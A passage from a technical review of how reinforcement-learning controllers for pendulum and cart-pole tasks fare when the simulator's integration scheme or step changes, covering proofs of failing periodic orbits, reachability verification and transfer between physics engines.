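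The bound on lost return from the earlier analysis halves when the step halves, but the actual gaps between E and SI shrank by only 30 to 40%. This is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit. A failure lowers the return by several hundred points even when the rod comes close to succeeding, so halving the error reduces the number of failures but does not much reduce the loss from each one.

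The small network behaves differently, losing 147 points under E at the native step and none at half that step. The worst run the search found for it under E lost 747 points in 1,000 steps, so unless the search missed a worse one, the network's bad runs are late swing-ups rather than endless rotations.

The deep network's mean return is slightly higher under E, by 11 points. Chance would not easily produce that difference in 100 paired runs, and the extra energy may shorten some swing-ups. The mean absolute difference is 18 with a standard deviation of 38, so the return barely changed for most starts and changed a lot for a few. If the means and the differences come from the same episodes, gains averaged about 14.5 points and losses about 3.5 over all starts.

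These results do not show which simulator is closer to a real pendulum that receives a new torque every 0.05 seconds, because the study has no runs with that control period and a very small integration step. Cyranka and colleagues also proved that the Landajuela formula has bad orbits under both schemes at steps as short as 0.001 seconds, where the two schemes nearly agree, so the crudeness of explicit Euler does not explain all the bad orbits.

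### The cart-pole scores

The cart-pole comparison, where E is the native scheme, has three controllers: the deep network, the 25-neuron copy, and a formula tuned with CMA-ES.

| Controller | E, 0.01 (native) | SI, 0.01 | E, 0.005 | SI, 0.005 | E/SI difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 334.3 ± 37 | 220.2 ± 96.7 | 632.2 ± 119.3 | 474.6 ± 194.3 | 121.9 ± 88.9 |
| Small network | 332.9 ± 79.2 | 273.3 ± 128.7 | 683.7 ± 103.3 | 585.1 ± 229.1 | 86.6 ± 135.1 |
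| Deep network | 382.9 ± 9 | 381.2 ± 9.1 | 764.0 ± 18.1 | 760.9 ± 18.4 | 1.7 ± 0.9 |

On the native scale, the means become:

| Controller | E, 0.01 | E, 0.005 | SI, 0.01 | SI, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 334 | 316 | 220 | 237 |
| Small network | 333 | 342 | 273 | 293 |
| Deep network | 383 | 382 | 381 | 380 |

Again, the scheme matters more than the step. Halving the step under E lowers the formula's return by 18 points, while switching to SI at the native step lowers it by 114. The same switch lowers the small network's return by 60 points, but the network's average difference of 86.6 has a standard deviation of 135, so the loss is concentrated in some starts.

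The deep network's average score falls by 1.7 points. The average absolute change per start is also 1.7, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so practically every episode lost a point or two. Starting the swing-up one step (0.01 seconds) late would lower the score by about 2 points, because it adds a step of hanging at −1 and removes a step of balancing at +1.

The deep network evidently does not depend on the energy that explicit Euler adds to a swinging pole, since its score hardly changes when that energy disappears. The formula's drop from 334 to 220 might mean that it does depend on this energy, but Cyranka and colleagues did not test for that, and the formula has another weakness that could explain the drop.

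That weakness is visible in the formula itself, which the appendix of Cyranka and colleagues gives as

$$u = -\frac{6.76\sin\theta + 3.62\,\theta'}{0.14 + 0.75\,(3.25\sin\theta + 0.66\,\theta')(9.13\sin\theta + 1.20\,\theta')}.$$

The formula does not include the cart's position or velocity. It can still swing up and balance the pole, because a push on the cart turns the pole one way when it stands and the other way when it hangs, so the same law damps at the top and adds energy at the bottom. But it cannot keep the cart on the track. In one run under SI, the cart accelerated away while the pole held a steady lean of about 0.01 radians. In such a run, the reward, $\cos\theta$, stays close to its maximum until the cart leaves its allowed range and the episode ends.

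The formula is also very steep near upright, where its denominator is about 0.14, so the output is roughly $-48\,\theta - 26\,\theta'$. An angular velocity of 0.04 radians per second is enough to trigger full force, but one full push at $h = 0.01$ changes the angular velocity by about 0.4, ten times as much. The controller therefore overshoots and pushes back at full force on the next step. Because it switches this hard on every step, its behavior depends closely on the simulator's time step, whatever its average return.

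### A runaway that the return misses

Because $\cos\theta$ takes no account of the cart, Cyranka and colleagues also computed a penalty per step of

$$-\cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta'^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x'^2,$$

with early termination switched off. Lower totals are better. The table gives the results over 100 episodes at the native step.

| Controller | E (native) | SI |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2,257 ± 234 | 3,123 ± 720 |
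| Small network | 404 ± 148 | 1,413 ± 9,670 |
| Deep network | 426 ± 72 | 336 ± 65 |

In the native simulator, the small and deep networks perform similarly, and the formula scores more than five times as high as either because the cart and pole move much faster under its control. The deep network improves under SI.

The small network's entry under SI has a standard deviation nearly seven times its mean. A single run with a penalty of about 97,000 would account for nearly all of this spread, and the other 99 runs would then average around 440, close to the native figure of 404. So the controller seems to have behaved normally from 99 starts and sent the cart off at very high speed from the other one. The size of that failure would not show up in the ordinary return, which cannot fall below −500.

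### Does robustness grow with the number of parameters?

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that larger controllers are more robust. They say this contrasts starkly with common beliefs and with examples from other domains. Their introduction calls robustness "inversely proportional" to the number of parameters, but the surrounding text and a later section show that they mean the opposite.

On both problems, controllers with more parameters lose less return when the scheme changes at the native step. On the pendulum, the formulas have 4 constants, the small network has 51 weights and biases if it takes the usual three inputs, and the deep network has far more. On the cart-pole, the formula has 8 constants, the small network has fewer than 200 parameters, and the deep network has about 120,000.

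The comparison covers three controller sizes on each of two problems, with only one network at each of the two larger sizes. A deep network trained from a different random seed might transfer worse, and the table doesn't show by how much. The formulas provide less evidence than their number suggests, because two of the three for the pendulum are nearly the same controller. The Landajuela formula is more informative because it came from a different group and a different method, so its failure under E cannot be an artefact of copying a TD3 network.

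Controller size is also confounded with how each controller was trained. A final stage tuned the formulas' few constants to one deterministic simulator, whereas TD3's learning rule adds small random noise to the actions it evaluates, which could discourage a network from relying on exact timing. A fair comparison would put a formula and a network through the same final stage, but the study doesn't include one. The cart-pole controllers also use different information, because the formula ignores two of the four state variables. Adding a term for the cart's position would require only one more constant and might improve robustness more than adding a thousand weights to a network.

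The small pendulum network gives a reason to doubt that parameter count determines robustness. With about 50 parameters, it scores −145 under E at $h = 0.025$, against −139 for the deep network and between −455 and −510 for the formulas. About 50 parameters are therefore enough for robustness at that setting. Native return does not predict robustness either, since the Landajuela formula and the deep network differ by one point natively and by 565 under E.

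Counterexamples in both directions from outside the study make a general law based on parameter count unlikely, though neither tests a change of scheme on the pendulum. The gentle controller for a frictionless cart has only two constants, yet it scored about the same under E, SI and the exact motion. With the deep networks that Young and Pugeault tested on the walker and cheetah tasks, tiny differences grew despite good average scores.

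A more direct test would train networks of several widths from scratch, with perhaps a dozen random seeds each, and tune formulas of several lengths with the same optimiser and inputs. It would keep the control period fixed while changing the scheme and integration step. Present evidence supports a narrower finding than the one about parameters. On two small problems, short formulas tuned to one simulator lost much of their return under another scheme, while the deep networks behind most of them did not.

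## Finding and proving trajectories that never reach the target

A mean over 100 test episodes can easily miss a rare failure. The episodes also start only from the benchmark's initial states, which never include a pendulum already spinning at full speed, and cart-pole episodes end as soon as the cart leaves its track. Cyranka and colleagues therefore searched deliberately for initial states that lead to failure, then proved that some of the trajectories they found really exist.

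Their definitions use a target state $\hat s$, a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ and an episode of $N$ steps. A persistent solution is a trajectory with

$$\|\hat s - s_j\| > \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } 0 \le j \le N.$$

A persistent periodic orbit satisfies the same inequality for every $j \ge 0$ and repeats, so that $s_{kn} = s_0$ for some period $n > 1$ and every whole number $k$. Angles that differ by a full turn count as equal, so a rod that rotates forever follows a periodic orbit.

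Neither definition guarantees that a trajectory is bad. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, a pole that wobbles by three degrees around upright counts as a persistent periodic orbit. A persistent solution may also reach the target soon after the episode ends. One short pendulum formula scored −7,527 over 1,000 steps of 0.0125 seconds under SI, then brought the rod close to upright after 17.8 seconds. During the episode, the motor was probably holding the rod 24 degrees from the bottom, where full torque balances gravity, because the reward there is about the same as the formula's average of −7.5 per step.

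### The search

The search uses CMA-ES, the evolutionary method that tuned the formulas, to look for the starting state that maximises the total penalty over a fixed episode, with the controller unchanged. For the pendulum, the penalty is the negative of the reward. For the cart-pole, it is the earlier penalty that also includes the speeds of the pole and the cart, again with early termination switched off. After several searches in each simulator, the program ranks the candidates, takes a stretch of each trajectory that nearly repeats, and applies Newton's method to look for an exact periodic orbit nearby. If it finds one, it attempts a proof. Otherwise, it tries to certify the bad trajectory itself, step by step.

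These are the worst pendulum returns that Cyranka and colleagues list, over 1,000 steps:

| Controller | SI, 0.05 | SI, 0.025 | E, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned formula | −9,869.6 | −1,995.7 | – |
| Landajuela formula | −873.8 | −1,667.6 | −5,391.1 |
| Small network | −926.8 | −1,578.4 | −747.3 |
| Deep network | −426.4 | −818.6 | −401.4 |

The largest loss, $-\pi^2$ per step, is the least worrying. It is the reward for hanging motionless straight down, where $\sin\theta$ and $\omega$ are both zero, so a tuned formula outputs no torque and the rod stays where it is. But this position is unstable, and a slight draught would free a real rod. With the CMA-ES-tuned formula, a small displacement from the bottom grows about tenfold every 0.85 seconds, and runs that began within 0.00001 radians of the bottom reached upright after 9 to 11 seconds.

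The Landajuela formula's score of −5,391.1 under explicit Euler is a real failure, because the rod keeps rotating. The deep network's worst run has about three times the penalty of its average episode, but the rod still reaches the upright position.

Cart-pole episodes last 2,000 steps. The score below is the negative of the penalty, so higher is better. Perfect balance scores 2,000.

| Controller | E, 0.01 | SI, 0.01 | E, 0.005 | SI, 0.005 |
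|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −29,878.0 | −41,447.2 | −8,694.3 | −11,204.3 |
| Small network | −520.9 | −2,684,696.8 | −2,343.8 | −798,442.3 |
| Deep network | 226.5 | 306.6 | −1,181.7 | −396,074.9 |

Under SI, halving the time step lowers the deep network's worst score from 306.6 to −396,074.9 but hardly changes its mean return when the returns are put on a common time scale. A score that low requires very high speed. If nearly all of the penalty comes from the cart, its root-mean-square speed is about 20 metres per second.

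The ordinary benchmark would have ended this run when the cart left its track. The network had never trained on positions beyond that point, so much of the loss measures its behaviour in positions it had not seen. That does not explain why the cart left the track in the first place at $h = 0.005$. The control period halved along with the integration step, so numerical error may not be the only cause of the runaway.

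The search tried pendulum starts at up to 8 radians per second, but benchmark episodes begin at no more than 1, so some of the bad starts it found would never occur in the benchmark. The cart-pole starts listed in the appendix all lie in a small box around a hanging pole, and many are on its edge, which suggests that worse starts exist outside. Failing to find a bad start also doesn't prove that a controller is safe, particularly when a bad region is small.

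### Proving that an orbit exists

A simulation that appears to repeat may only nearly repeat, and rounding errors can hide the difference. Cyranka and colleagues' proof method avoids this problem by expressing the orbit as the solution of an equation.

Let $g$ be one step of the simulator with the frozen controller inside it. For an orbit of $m$ steps, stack the unknown states into one long vector $X = (x_0, \dots, x_{m-1})$ and define

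$$G(X) = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 - g(x_0) \\ x_2 - g(x_1) \\ \vdots \\ x_0 + (2\pi j, 0) - g(x_{m-1}) \end{pmatrix},$$

where $j$ counts full turns. $G(X) = 0$ exactly when each state leads to the next and the last leads back to $x_0$. A pendulum orbit of 28 steps has 56 unknowns, and one of 1,870 steps has 3,740.

Newton's method supplies an approximate solution $\bar X$. Let $A$ be an approximate inverse of the matrix of derivatives $DG(\bar X)$, and consider the correction $T(X) = X - A\,G(X)$. The proof needs three bounds:

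$$\|A\,G(\bar X)\| \le Y, \qquad \|I - A\,DG(\bar X)\| \le Z_0,$$

$$\|A\,(DG(X) - DG(\bar X))\| \le Z_2 \quad \text{whenever } \|X - \bar X\| \le r_*.$$

$Y$ is how far one correction moves the computed orbit, $Z_0$ measures the error in the inverse, and $Z_2$ measures how much the derivatives change within a distance $r_*$. Inside that region, $T$ multiplies distances between points by at most $Z_0 + Z_2$. If this sum is below 1, then $T$ is a contraction. It also maps the ball of radius $r$ around $\bar X$ into itself when $Y + (Z_0 + Z_2)\,r \le r$, or

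$$r \ge \frac{Y}{1 - Z_0 - Z_2}.$$

So if some $r \le r_*$ satisfies this condition, applying $T$ repeatedly converges to its only fixed point in the ball. At that point $A\,G(X) = 0$, and because $A$ is invertible, $G(X) = 0$, so the ball contains a true orbit.

*A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics* (Alonso Mozo, Hénot and Lappicy, 2025) introduces the method for non-specialists and includes a small example. The map $x \mapsto 3.2\,x(1-x)$ has an orbit that alternates between two values. The rough guess is 0.513 and 0.799, and distance is the larger of the two errors. Then $Y$ is about 0.00046, $Z_0$ is zero up to rounding, and $Z_2$ is $22.2\,r_*$. With $r_* = 0.01$, $Z_2$ is 0.222, and the formula gives a radius of 0.0006. There is therefore a true orbit within 0.0006 of the guess, and no other within 0.01. Because 0.513 and 0.799 are much further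 apart than the radius, the orbit's two points are distinct and its period is two.

Rounding errors could invalidate the bounds, so the computer evaluates them with interval arithmetic. It stores each number as a lower and an upper limit, and each operation rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true result always lies between them.

The method also needs derivatives, which a clipped torque lacks at the points where clipping begins. Cyranka and colleagues therefore wrote the simulator to raise an error whenever an interval touches one of these points. If the computation finishes without an error, the function is smooth wherever the proof uses it.

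Some proofs fail even when an orbit looks periodic in simulation. For example, if a continuous motion has a period of 1.857 seconds, the period is not a whole number of 0.05-second steps, so the simulated states may circulate around a closed loop forever without landing on the same point twice. In these cases the program treats the time step $h$ as an additional unknown and adds one equation to fix the position along the orbit. The result is an exact orbit at a slightly different step, such as 0.0098 instead of 0.01.

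### Why long runs of wide networks resist direct enclosure

To certify a persistent solution that is not periodic, the program starts from a tiny interval and runs the whole episode in interval arithmetic. The interval widens at almost every step, an effect known as wrapping. One cause is that interval arithmetic treats quantities as unrelated even when they depend on each other. For example, if part of a network computes $10x - 9x$, which equals $x$, interval arithmetic returns an interval 19 times as wide as the interval for $x$.

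For one pendulum formula, a run of 1,000 steps needed at least 163 bits of precision, or about 49 decimal digits. If the interval used all of that precision, it widened by about 12% per step. The wide layers of the deep cart-pole network sum many terms that cancel, and its episodes here last 2,000 steps. Cyranka and colleagues could not enclose these runs, so the −396,074.9 is an unproven result from ordinary simulation.

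Orbit proofs avoid most of this widening. Every state in $X$ is an unknown with its own narrow interval, and each row of $G$ applies the simulator only once, so the widening doesn't carry over from one step to the next. The matrix $A$ accounts for how the steps depend on each other.

Cyranka and colleagues believed they had given the first proof of a periodic orbit for a deep network controller. Later work has applied the approach to much larger networks. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies an 896-dimensional map built from a complete transformer, the type of network used in language models. It proves that the map has an orbit of period 8 and that this orbit attracts nearby states.

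### What the theorems establish

The contraction method is Theorem 1 in the paper by Cyranka and colleagues. Theorems 2, 3, 4 and 6 apply it to periodic orbits, while the proof of Theorem 5 runs whole episodes in interval arithmetic.

| Theorem | Controller | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Landajuela formula, pendulum | Periodic orbits under SI and E at 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.001, and under E at 0.05 |
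| 3 | Gradient-tuned formula, pendulum | Periodic orbits under SI at 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125, and under E at 0.025 and 0.0125 |
| 4 | CMA-ES-tuned formula, pendulum | Periodic orbits under E at 0.05 and 0.0125 |
| 5 | Formula and small network, cart-pole | Persistent solutions of 2,000 steps under E and SI |
| 6 | Deep network, cart-pole | Periodic orbits under E and SI at steps within 2% of 0.01 and 0.005 |

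Theorem 3 includes the pendulum's native simulator. The gradient-tuned formula has orbits there that last 35 to 38 steps, or 1.75 to 1.9 seconds, and its SI orbits at the two shorter time steps last about as long. The formula therefore already had this weakness in the simulator used to tune it. Its average of −207 partly showed this, since the other controllers averaged between −149 and −165.

Theorem 2 gives a lower bound of 0.198 on the loss at each step of the Landajuela orbits. This bound is calculated from the formula's raw output, which is about −7.2 at the point where the loss is smallest. The benchmark clips the torque to −2 before calculating the loss, which lowers the loss at that point to 0.151. The total loss still grows without limit, so the conclusion holds.

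Some penalties in Theorem 5 are misprints. The theorem gives the formula's penalties as 266,000 under E and 377,000 under SI, about ten times the appendix's 26,674 and 37,746. It gives the small network's penalty under E as 6,263, but that is the value for a step of 0.0025, and the appendix gives about 519 for the native step of 0.01. The small network's penalty under SI is consistent throughout, at 2.68 million.

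The failure described in Theorem 6 is mild. On the deep network's orbits, the pole stays balanced with a slight wobble that repeats every 0.7 seconds, and it never leans more than 0.062 radians (about 3.5 degrees). The average penalty is between −0.89 and −0.92, where −1 is perfect. These orbits count as persistent only because $\varepsilon$ can be as small as 0.036.

Cyranka and colleagues also write that all of their proved orbits are necessarily stable, meaning that nearby trajectories stay close. The contraction argument does not show this, because it concerns the correction $T$ rather than the pendulum's motion and works equally well for unstable orbits. Alonso Mozo and colleagues used it to prove that more than 8,000 orbits exist for the map in the example above at various settings, and most of those orbits are unstable. Proving stability requires separately multiplying the derivative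 matrices of $g$ around the orbit and checking that every eigenvalue of the product is smaller than 1 in size. For the Landajuela formula under explicit Euler at 0.05, the better evidence of stability is a plot of 100 simulated runs, in which some trajectories settle into rotation.

### An orbit that the native step concealed

The Landajuela orbits exist at many step sizes, so one can ask whether they are artefacts of the integrator. Multiplying the number of steps in each orbit by the step size gives its period in seconds.

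| Step (s) | Steps under E | Period under E (s) | Steps under SI | Period under SI (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28 | 1.40 | – | – |
| 0.025 | 55 | 1.38 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 166 | 1.66 | 202 | 2.02 |
| 0.005 | 358 | 1.79 | 398 | 1.99 |
| 0.0025 | 721 | 1.80 | 760 | 1.90 |
| 0.001 | 1,839 | 1.84 | 1,870 | 1.87 |

The gap between the schemes falls from 0.36 seconds at $h = 0.01$ to 0.03 at $h = 0.001$, roughly in proportion to the step, as expected for two first-order approximations to the same motion. This suggests that the continuous-time pendulum, driven by this formula, also has an orbit, with a period of about 1.85 seconds, but the theorems cover only the simulated systems.

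Integrators can produce orbits that the differential equation does not have, so simulated orbits call for caution. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) describes a differential equation whose solutions near the origin all decay to it, but whose numerical solution settles into a cycle of four steps. Such a cycle lasts $4h$ seconds, so its duration goes to zero as $h$ does. The Landajuela orbits instead take more steps as $h$ shrinks, while their duration approaches a fixed value.

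An energy calculation that uses no time step supports the inference. Suppose the formula updates its torque continuously and the rod passes upright at angular velocity $\omega_0$. The formula brakes at full torque, so on the way down the other side

$$\omega^2 = \omega_0^2 + 30(1 - \cos\theta) - 12\,\theta.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\sin\theta = 0.4$, where it equals $\omega_0^2 - 2.43$. The motor therefore cannot stop the rod above about 1.56 radians per second, the limit rounded to 1.6 earlier. A faster rod falls, gains energy through the lower half and reaches the speed limit of 8 just after the bottom. If the torque follows the formula from there, the rod returns to the top with $\omega_0 \approx 1.79$, which is too fast for the motor to stop. One revolution takes about 1.86 seconds, between the two periods in the last row of the table. The speed limit also erases any difference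 between one revolution and the next, so the orbit should attract nearby trajectories strongly.

Why, then, does the native simulator show no sign of it? Under SI, the states in the appendix imply a speed at upright of about 1.78 radians per second at $h = 0.001$ and 1.69 at $h = 0.01$. On a straight line through these values the speed drops below 1.56 at a step slightly above 0.02 seconds, so at the native 0.05 the motor can catch the rod. The extrapolation is crude, but it agrees with the search. At $h = 0.025$ under SI, 1,000 steps of endless rotation would cost roughly 3,500, while the worst run that the search found cost 1,667.6. (The caption of a plot in the paper claims periodic orbits at this setting too, but Theorem 2 does not cover it.)

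So a shorter step, which is normally more accurate, exposes a fault that the benchmark's coarse step hid. In all of these runs, the control period shrank along with the integration step, so it is still unknown whether a real pendulum with a new torque every 0.05 seconds would rotate.

### The fault is not near upright

Close to the top the Landajuela formula is sound under both schemes. There it reduces to $u \approx -20.47\,\theta - 3.12\,\omega + 0.27$. Measured from the resting angle, which is one degree off vertical, the angular acceleration is $-46.41\,\theta - 9.36\,\omega$. At $h = 0.05$, one step multiplies the pair $(\theta, \omega)$ by

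$$M_{\text{E}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.05 \\ -2.3205 & 0.532 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{SI}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8840 & 0.0266 \\ -2.3205 & 0.532 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have complex eigenvalues. Their magnitude is the square root of the determinant, which is $\sqrt{0.648} = 0.805$ for E and $\sqrt{0.532} = 0.729$ for SI. Both are below 1, so small deviations die out in either simulator.

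This controller would therefore pass a stability test at the target in both. Balancing and rotating are both attracting motions, and the starting state determines which one a run ends in. The linear law holds only while the torque is below its limit, which for a rod at rest means within about six degrees of vertical. The search and the orbit proofs can examine what happens beyond that range.

### Could an adversary exploit these orbits?

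Cyranka and colleagues warn that an adversary who knows the simulation setup and the bad orbits could steer a system towards them, which might damage a physical machine. The theorems prove that the orbits exist, but whether an adversary could use them this way depends on what the adversary can reach.

An attacker who wants to change the scheme or the time step needs access to the simulator's code. A deployed machine has no integration scheme, but someone who could change the speed of its control loop could attack it in a similar way. An attacker could also choose the machine's state by setting the start of an episode or by pushing the machine. For the Landajuela formula, one push may be enough. If the continuous-time orbit is real, a rod that passes upright at more than 1.56 radians per second will keep rotating without further pushes. Starts that leave the rod almost exactly at the bottom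 are useless for an attack, because the smallest disturbance ends the failure.

The number of starting states that lead to a bad orbit matters at least as much. Under explicit Euler with a time step of 0.05, the spread of the scores implied that about 62% of the Landajuela formula's episodes fail, so failures can be found without an adversarial search. For the deep pendulum network, the search found no stable orbit. The paper gives no figures for cases between these extremes. It lists the starting states that the search found, but the search looks for the worst one, so its results don't show how common such states are.

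Counting the trajectories that never reach the target is feasible for small problems. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) counts them for controllers on finite grids by following every state until it reaches the goal, gets stuck elsewhere or enters a cycle. The pendulum has only two state variables, so a fine grid of starting states would give a good estimate. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) proposes a score that takes less computation. It makes a histogram of where simulated runs end, adds up the significant peaks outside the goal and divides by the peak at the goal. This score could be misleading for a rotating rod, because the final states spread out along the whole orbit and may form no peak high enough to count.

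### Verifying that no bad trajectory exists

An orbit proof shows that a controller can fail, while reachability tools are meant to prove that it cannot fail from a given set of starting states. They compute a region that contains every state the system can reach from that set, then check that the region ends up inside the goal and avoids unsafe states. Recent tools differ in how they define the system.

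Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, verify the explicit Euler map

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + (F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon)\,\delta,$$

with time step $\delta$ and a bounded disturbance $\epsilon$. Their tool, CLIPPER, splits the problem into smaller cases wherever its bounds are too loose. On 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition, with horizons of 10 to 50 steps, it certified six of the eight whose specifications hold. The best rival, CORA, solved eight of the 12 problems to CLIPPER's ten, counting those where the specification is false and the task is only to compute the reachable region. Akinwande and colleagues note that good performance in continuous time does not automatically carry over to the discrete setting.

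The caveat also applies to the certificates. The frictionless-cart controller that works only under explicit Euler could be certified and still fail on a real cart. In principle, a certificate can cover both explicit Euler and SI by allowing for a disturbance in the position equation. SI moves the position using the velocity plus $\delta$ times the acceleration, so a disturbance as large as that added term is enough. On the pendulum with a time step of 0.05, the disturbance would be up to 1.05 radians per second, which would probably make the bounds too loose to prove anything.

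Other papers bound the discretisation error. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) verifies an explicit Euler model, bounds its one-step error by assuming limits on how quickly the functions involved can change, and uses these bounds to derive conditions that also hold for the continuous system. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) similarly bounds how much a safety certificate can worsen between checks. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) mentions another option, validated solvers such as CAPD and VNODE-LP, which return an interval guaranteed to contain the exact solution.

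*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) encloses the continuous motion directly. The controller's action stays constant for one control period, and within that period the tool represents all possible motions by a polynomial plus an interval that bounds what the polynomial leaves out. The control period is then part of the system, while the tool's own time step affects only how tight the bounds are. Such a certificate holds for the exact motion and does not depend on an integration scheme. The over-approximation still builds up over long horizons, which also kept Cyranka and colleagues from enclosing the deep network's runs.

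Among the controllers in the study, several formulas provably have orbits that never reach the target, but nobody has proved that the deep pendulum network has no such orbits.

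## Transfer between physics engines

Robotics researchers often train a controller in one physics engine and test it in another before risking a real robot. Switching engines usually changes the integration scheme and sometimes the time step. It also changes how the simulator handles contacts, joints and motors, so a controller may fail in the second engine for reasons unrelated to integration.

### What else changes with the engine

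*Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Sim-to-Sim Transfer* describes the transfer of one walking controller between physics engines. The controller is a neural network for ANYmal-C, a robot with four legs and twelve joints. It learned to walk in Isaac Lab, a training framework that runs on NVIDIA's PhysX engine, and then ran in MuJoCo with the same weights. Both simulators ran 200 physics steps per second and received 50 actions per second from the controller.

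PhysX mostly treats surfaces as rigid and prevents them from overlapping, while MuJoCo's contacts are soft. A gait that relies on a sharp push from rigid ground may wobble on MuJoCo's softer floor. PhysX also corrects constraints one at a time in repeated sweeps, whereas MuJoCo solves for all of them together. The solver's tolerance matters too, since stopping the solver early can make even two versions of MuJoCo produce different results.

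Physics engines also differ in how they model joints. Some store the position of every link separately and hold the links together with corrective forces, so a knee can come slightly apart in a hard landing. MuJoCo stores joint angles, which rules this out. The limits on a joint's range are also constraints, and like contacts they can be hard in one engine and springy in another.

Each engine usually has its own model file for the robot. The two ANYmal files came from different collections and list the joints in different orders. MuJoCo's file lists them leg by leg, while Isaac's lists each joint on all four legs before the next joint. Without reordering, the second number in the network's output would move the left front thigh in MuJoCo and another leg's hip in Isaac. Sharing a file does not always help, because engines can interpret it differently. Bullet, for example, moves the centre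 of a capsule-shaped pole unless the file already places it according to Bullet's convention.

The motors needed the largest adjustment. The network outputs target angles, and a spring-like rule converts each joint's distance from its target into a torque. With the stiffness of 40 used in training, the robot was severely unstable in MuJoCo. The network stayed frozen, and the robot walked only after the stiffness was raised to 100, which multiplied the torque for a given distance by 2.5. The gaits then looked alike in the two simulators, although over 25 seconds the robot's positions differed by root-mean-square distances of about 0.41 metres in one direction and 0.46 in the other.

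### Controllers moved between Bullet, MuJoCo and ODE

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, ran the same kind of test with 2,400 controllers. They used seven training algorithms, two or three per task, on five tasks that already existed for more than one engine. For each combination of task, algorithm and engine, they trained 100 networks from different random seeds. They then ran every frozen network 100 times in each version of its task. All the networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and they did not tune the training settings.

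The cart-pole task came in three versions. One used Bullet, one used ODE (an older open-source engine), and the third was OpenAI Gym's hand-written equations. Balancing the pole for a whole episode earns 200. These are the average returns of networks trained with PPO, a common algorithm:

| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 194.8 | 25.5 | 13.3 |
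| Gym | 18.1 | 193.2 | 75.6 |
| ODE | 22.5 | 118.0 | 195.0 |

All three groups of controllers learned the task almost perfectly. Transfer between Gym and ODE was partly successful, but hardly any controllers worked when moved to or from Bullet. Networks moved from ODE to Gym averaged 118, with a standard deviation of 66. Most of them reached about 200 and others failed, so the result depended a good deal on the random seed.

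The remaining tasks each had a Bullet version and a MuJoCo version. The inverted pendulum is again a pole on a cart, and the double pendulum has a second pole on top of the first. The ant is a four-legged walker.

| Task and algorithm | Bullet (native) | Bullet to MuJoCo | MuJoCo (native) | MuJoCo to Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 174.5 | 6.0 | 17.3 | 104.9 |
| Inverted pendulum, TD3 | 182.0 | 2.4 | 198.9 | 111.6 |
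| Inverted pendulum, SAC | 152.8 | 2.4 | 199.5 | 130.2 |
| Double pendulum, DDPG | 1,488 | 112 | 1,762 | 401 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | 1,855 | 95 | 1,709 | 1,141 |
| Ant, TD3 | 2,012 | −1,407 | 600 | 345 |
| Ant, SAC | 956 | −155 | 138 | 448 |

In every row, controllers from MuJoCo did better in Bullet than controllers from Bullet did in MuJoCo. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to train in if the controller has to work elsewhere. Chance does not explain the pattern, since the 130.2 for SAC, averaged over 100 networks, has a standard error of about 3, and the 2.4 in the other direction has a standard error of about 0.04.

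### Why the transfer looks one-sided

The DDPG results cast doubt on that conclusion. The DDPG networks trained in MuJoCo never learned to balance there and averaged 17.3 out of 200, yet they averaged 104.9 in Bullet. The TD3 and SAC networks, which had mastered the MuJoCo task, scored only 112 and 130 in Bullet. Much of the apparent success of the transfer may therefore be due to the pole falling more slowly in Bullet. Scoring an untrained network in each version would show whether this is so, but the study does not include that test.

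The score of 2.4 for transfer from Bullet to MuJoCo is too low to come from a slight mismatch in physics. A controller earns one point for each step the pole stays up, and each step in Gym's MuJoCo version lasts 0.04 seconds, so the pole fell past the limit of 0.2 radians within about a tenth of a second. A pole that starts almost upright would take more than half a second to lean that far by itself. Constant full force on the cart would tip it over in about two steps, as roughly estimated from the sizes in the model file. The controllers from Bullet must therefore have been pushing the pole over almost as fast as the motor allowed. A wrongly scaled force could cause this, as could inputs that have a different meaning in the MuJoCo version.

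A difference in inputs is a likely cause. Gym's MuJoCo version of *Inverted Pendulum* has four: the cart's position, the pole's angle and their velocities. PyBullet's standard version has five because it replaces the angle with its cosine and sine. A network built for one version cannot run on the other without conversion, and Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro do not describe any. They also do not give integration steps or control periods.

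For the ant, the inputs reportedly differ between the two engines. Most of the variables in the Bullet version are dummies, so a network trained there learns nothing useful about them. When MuJoCo fills those inputs with real measurements, the untrained weights can cause arbitrary leg movements. A network transferred from MuJoCo to Bullet loses information instead, which is often less harmful. This difference alone would make transfer work better in one direction than the other, regardless of the integrators.

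The ant results also show that comparing a controller's returns in two engines can be misleading. The TD3 controllers trained in MuJoCo kept about 60% of their return in Bullet (345 against 600), which the paper counts as good transfer. But the two versions of the task may not scale rewards the same way. Controllers trained in Bullet earned 2,012 there, so the transferred controllers reached only 17% of that return. For half cheetah, the fifth task, average returns were negative in both engines even for controllers tested in the engine they were trained in, while standing still in MuJoCo would have scored about zero. These controllers had learned too little for their results to tell us much about transfer.

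### Training in three simulators at once

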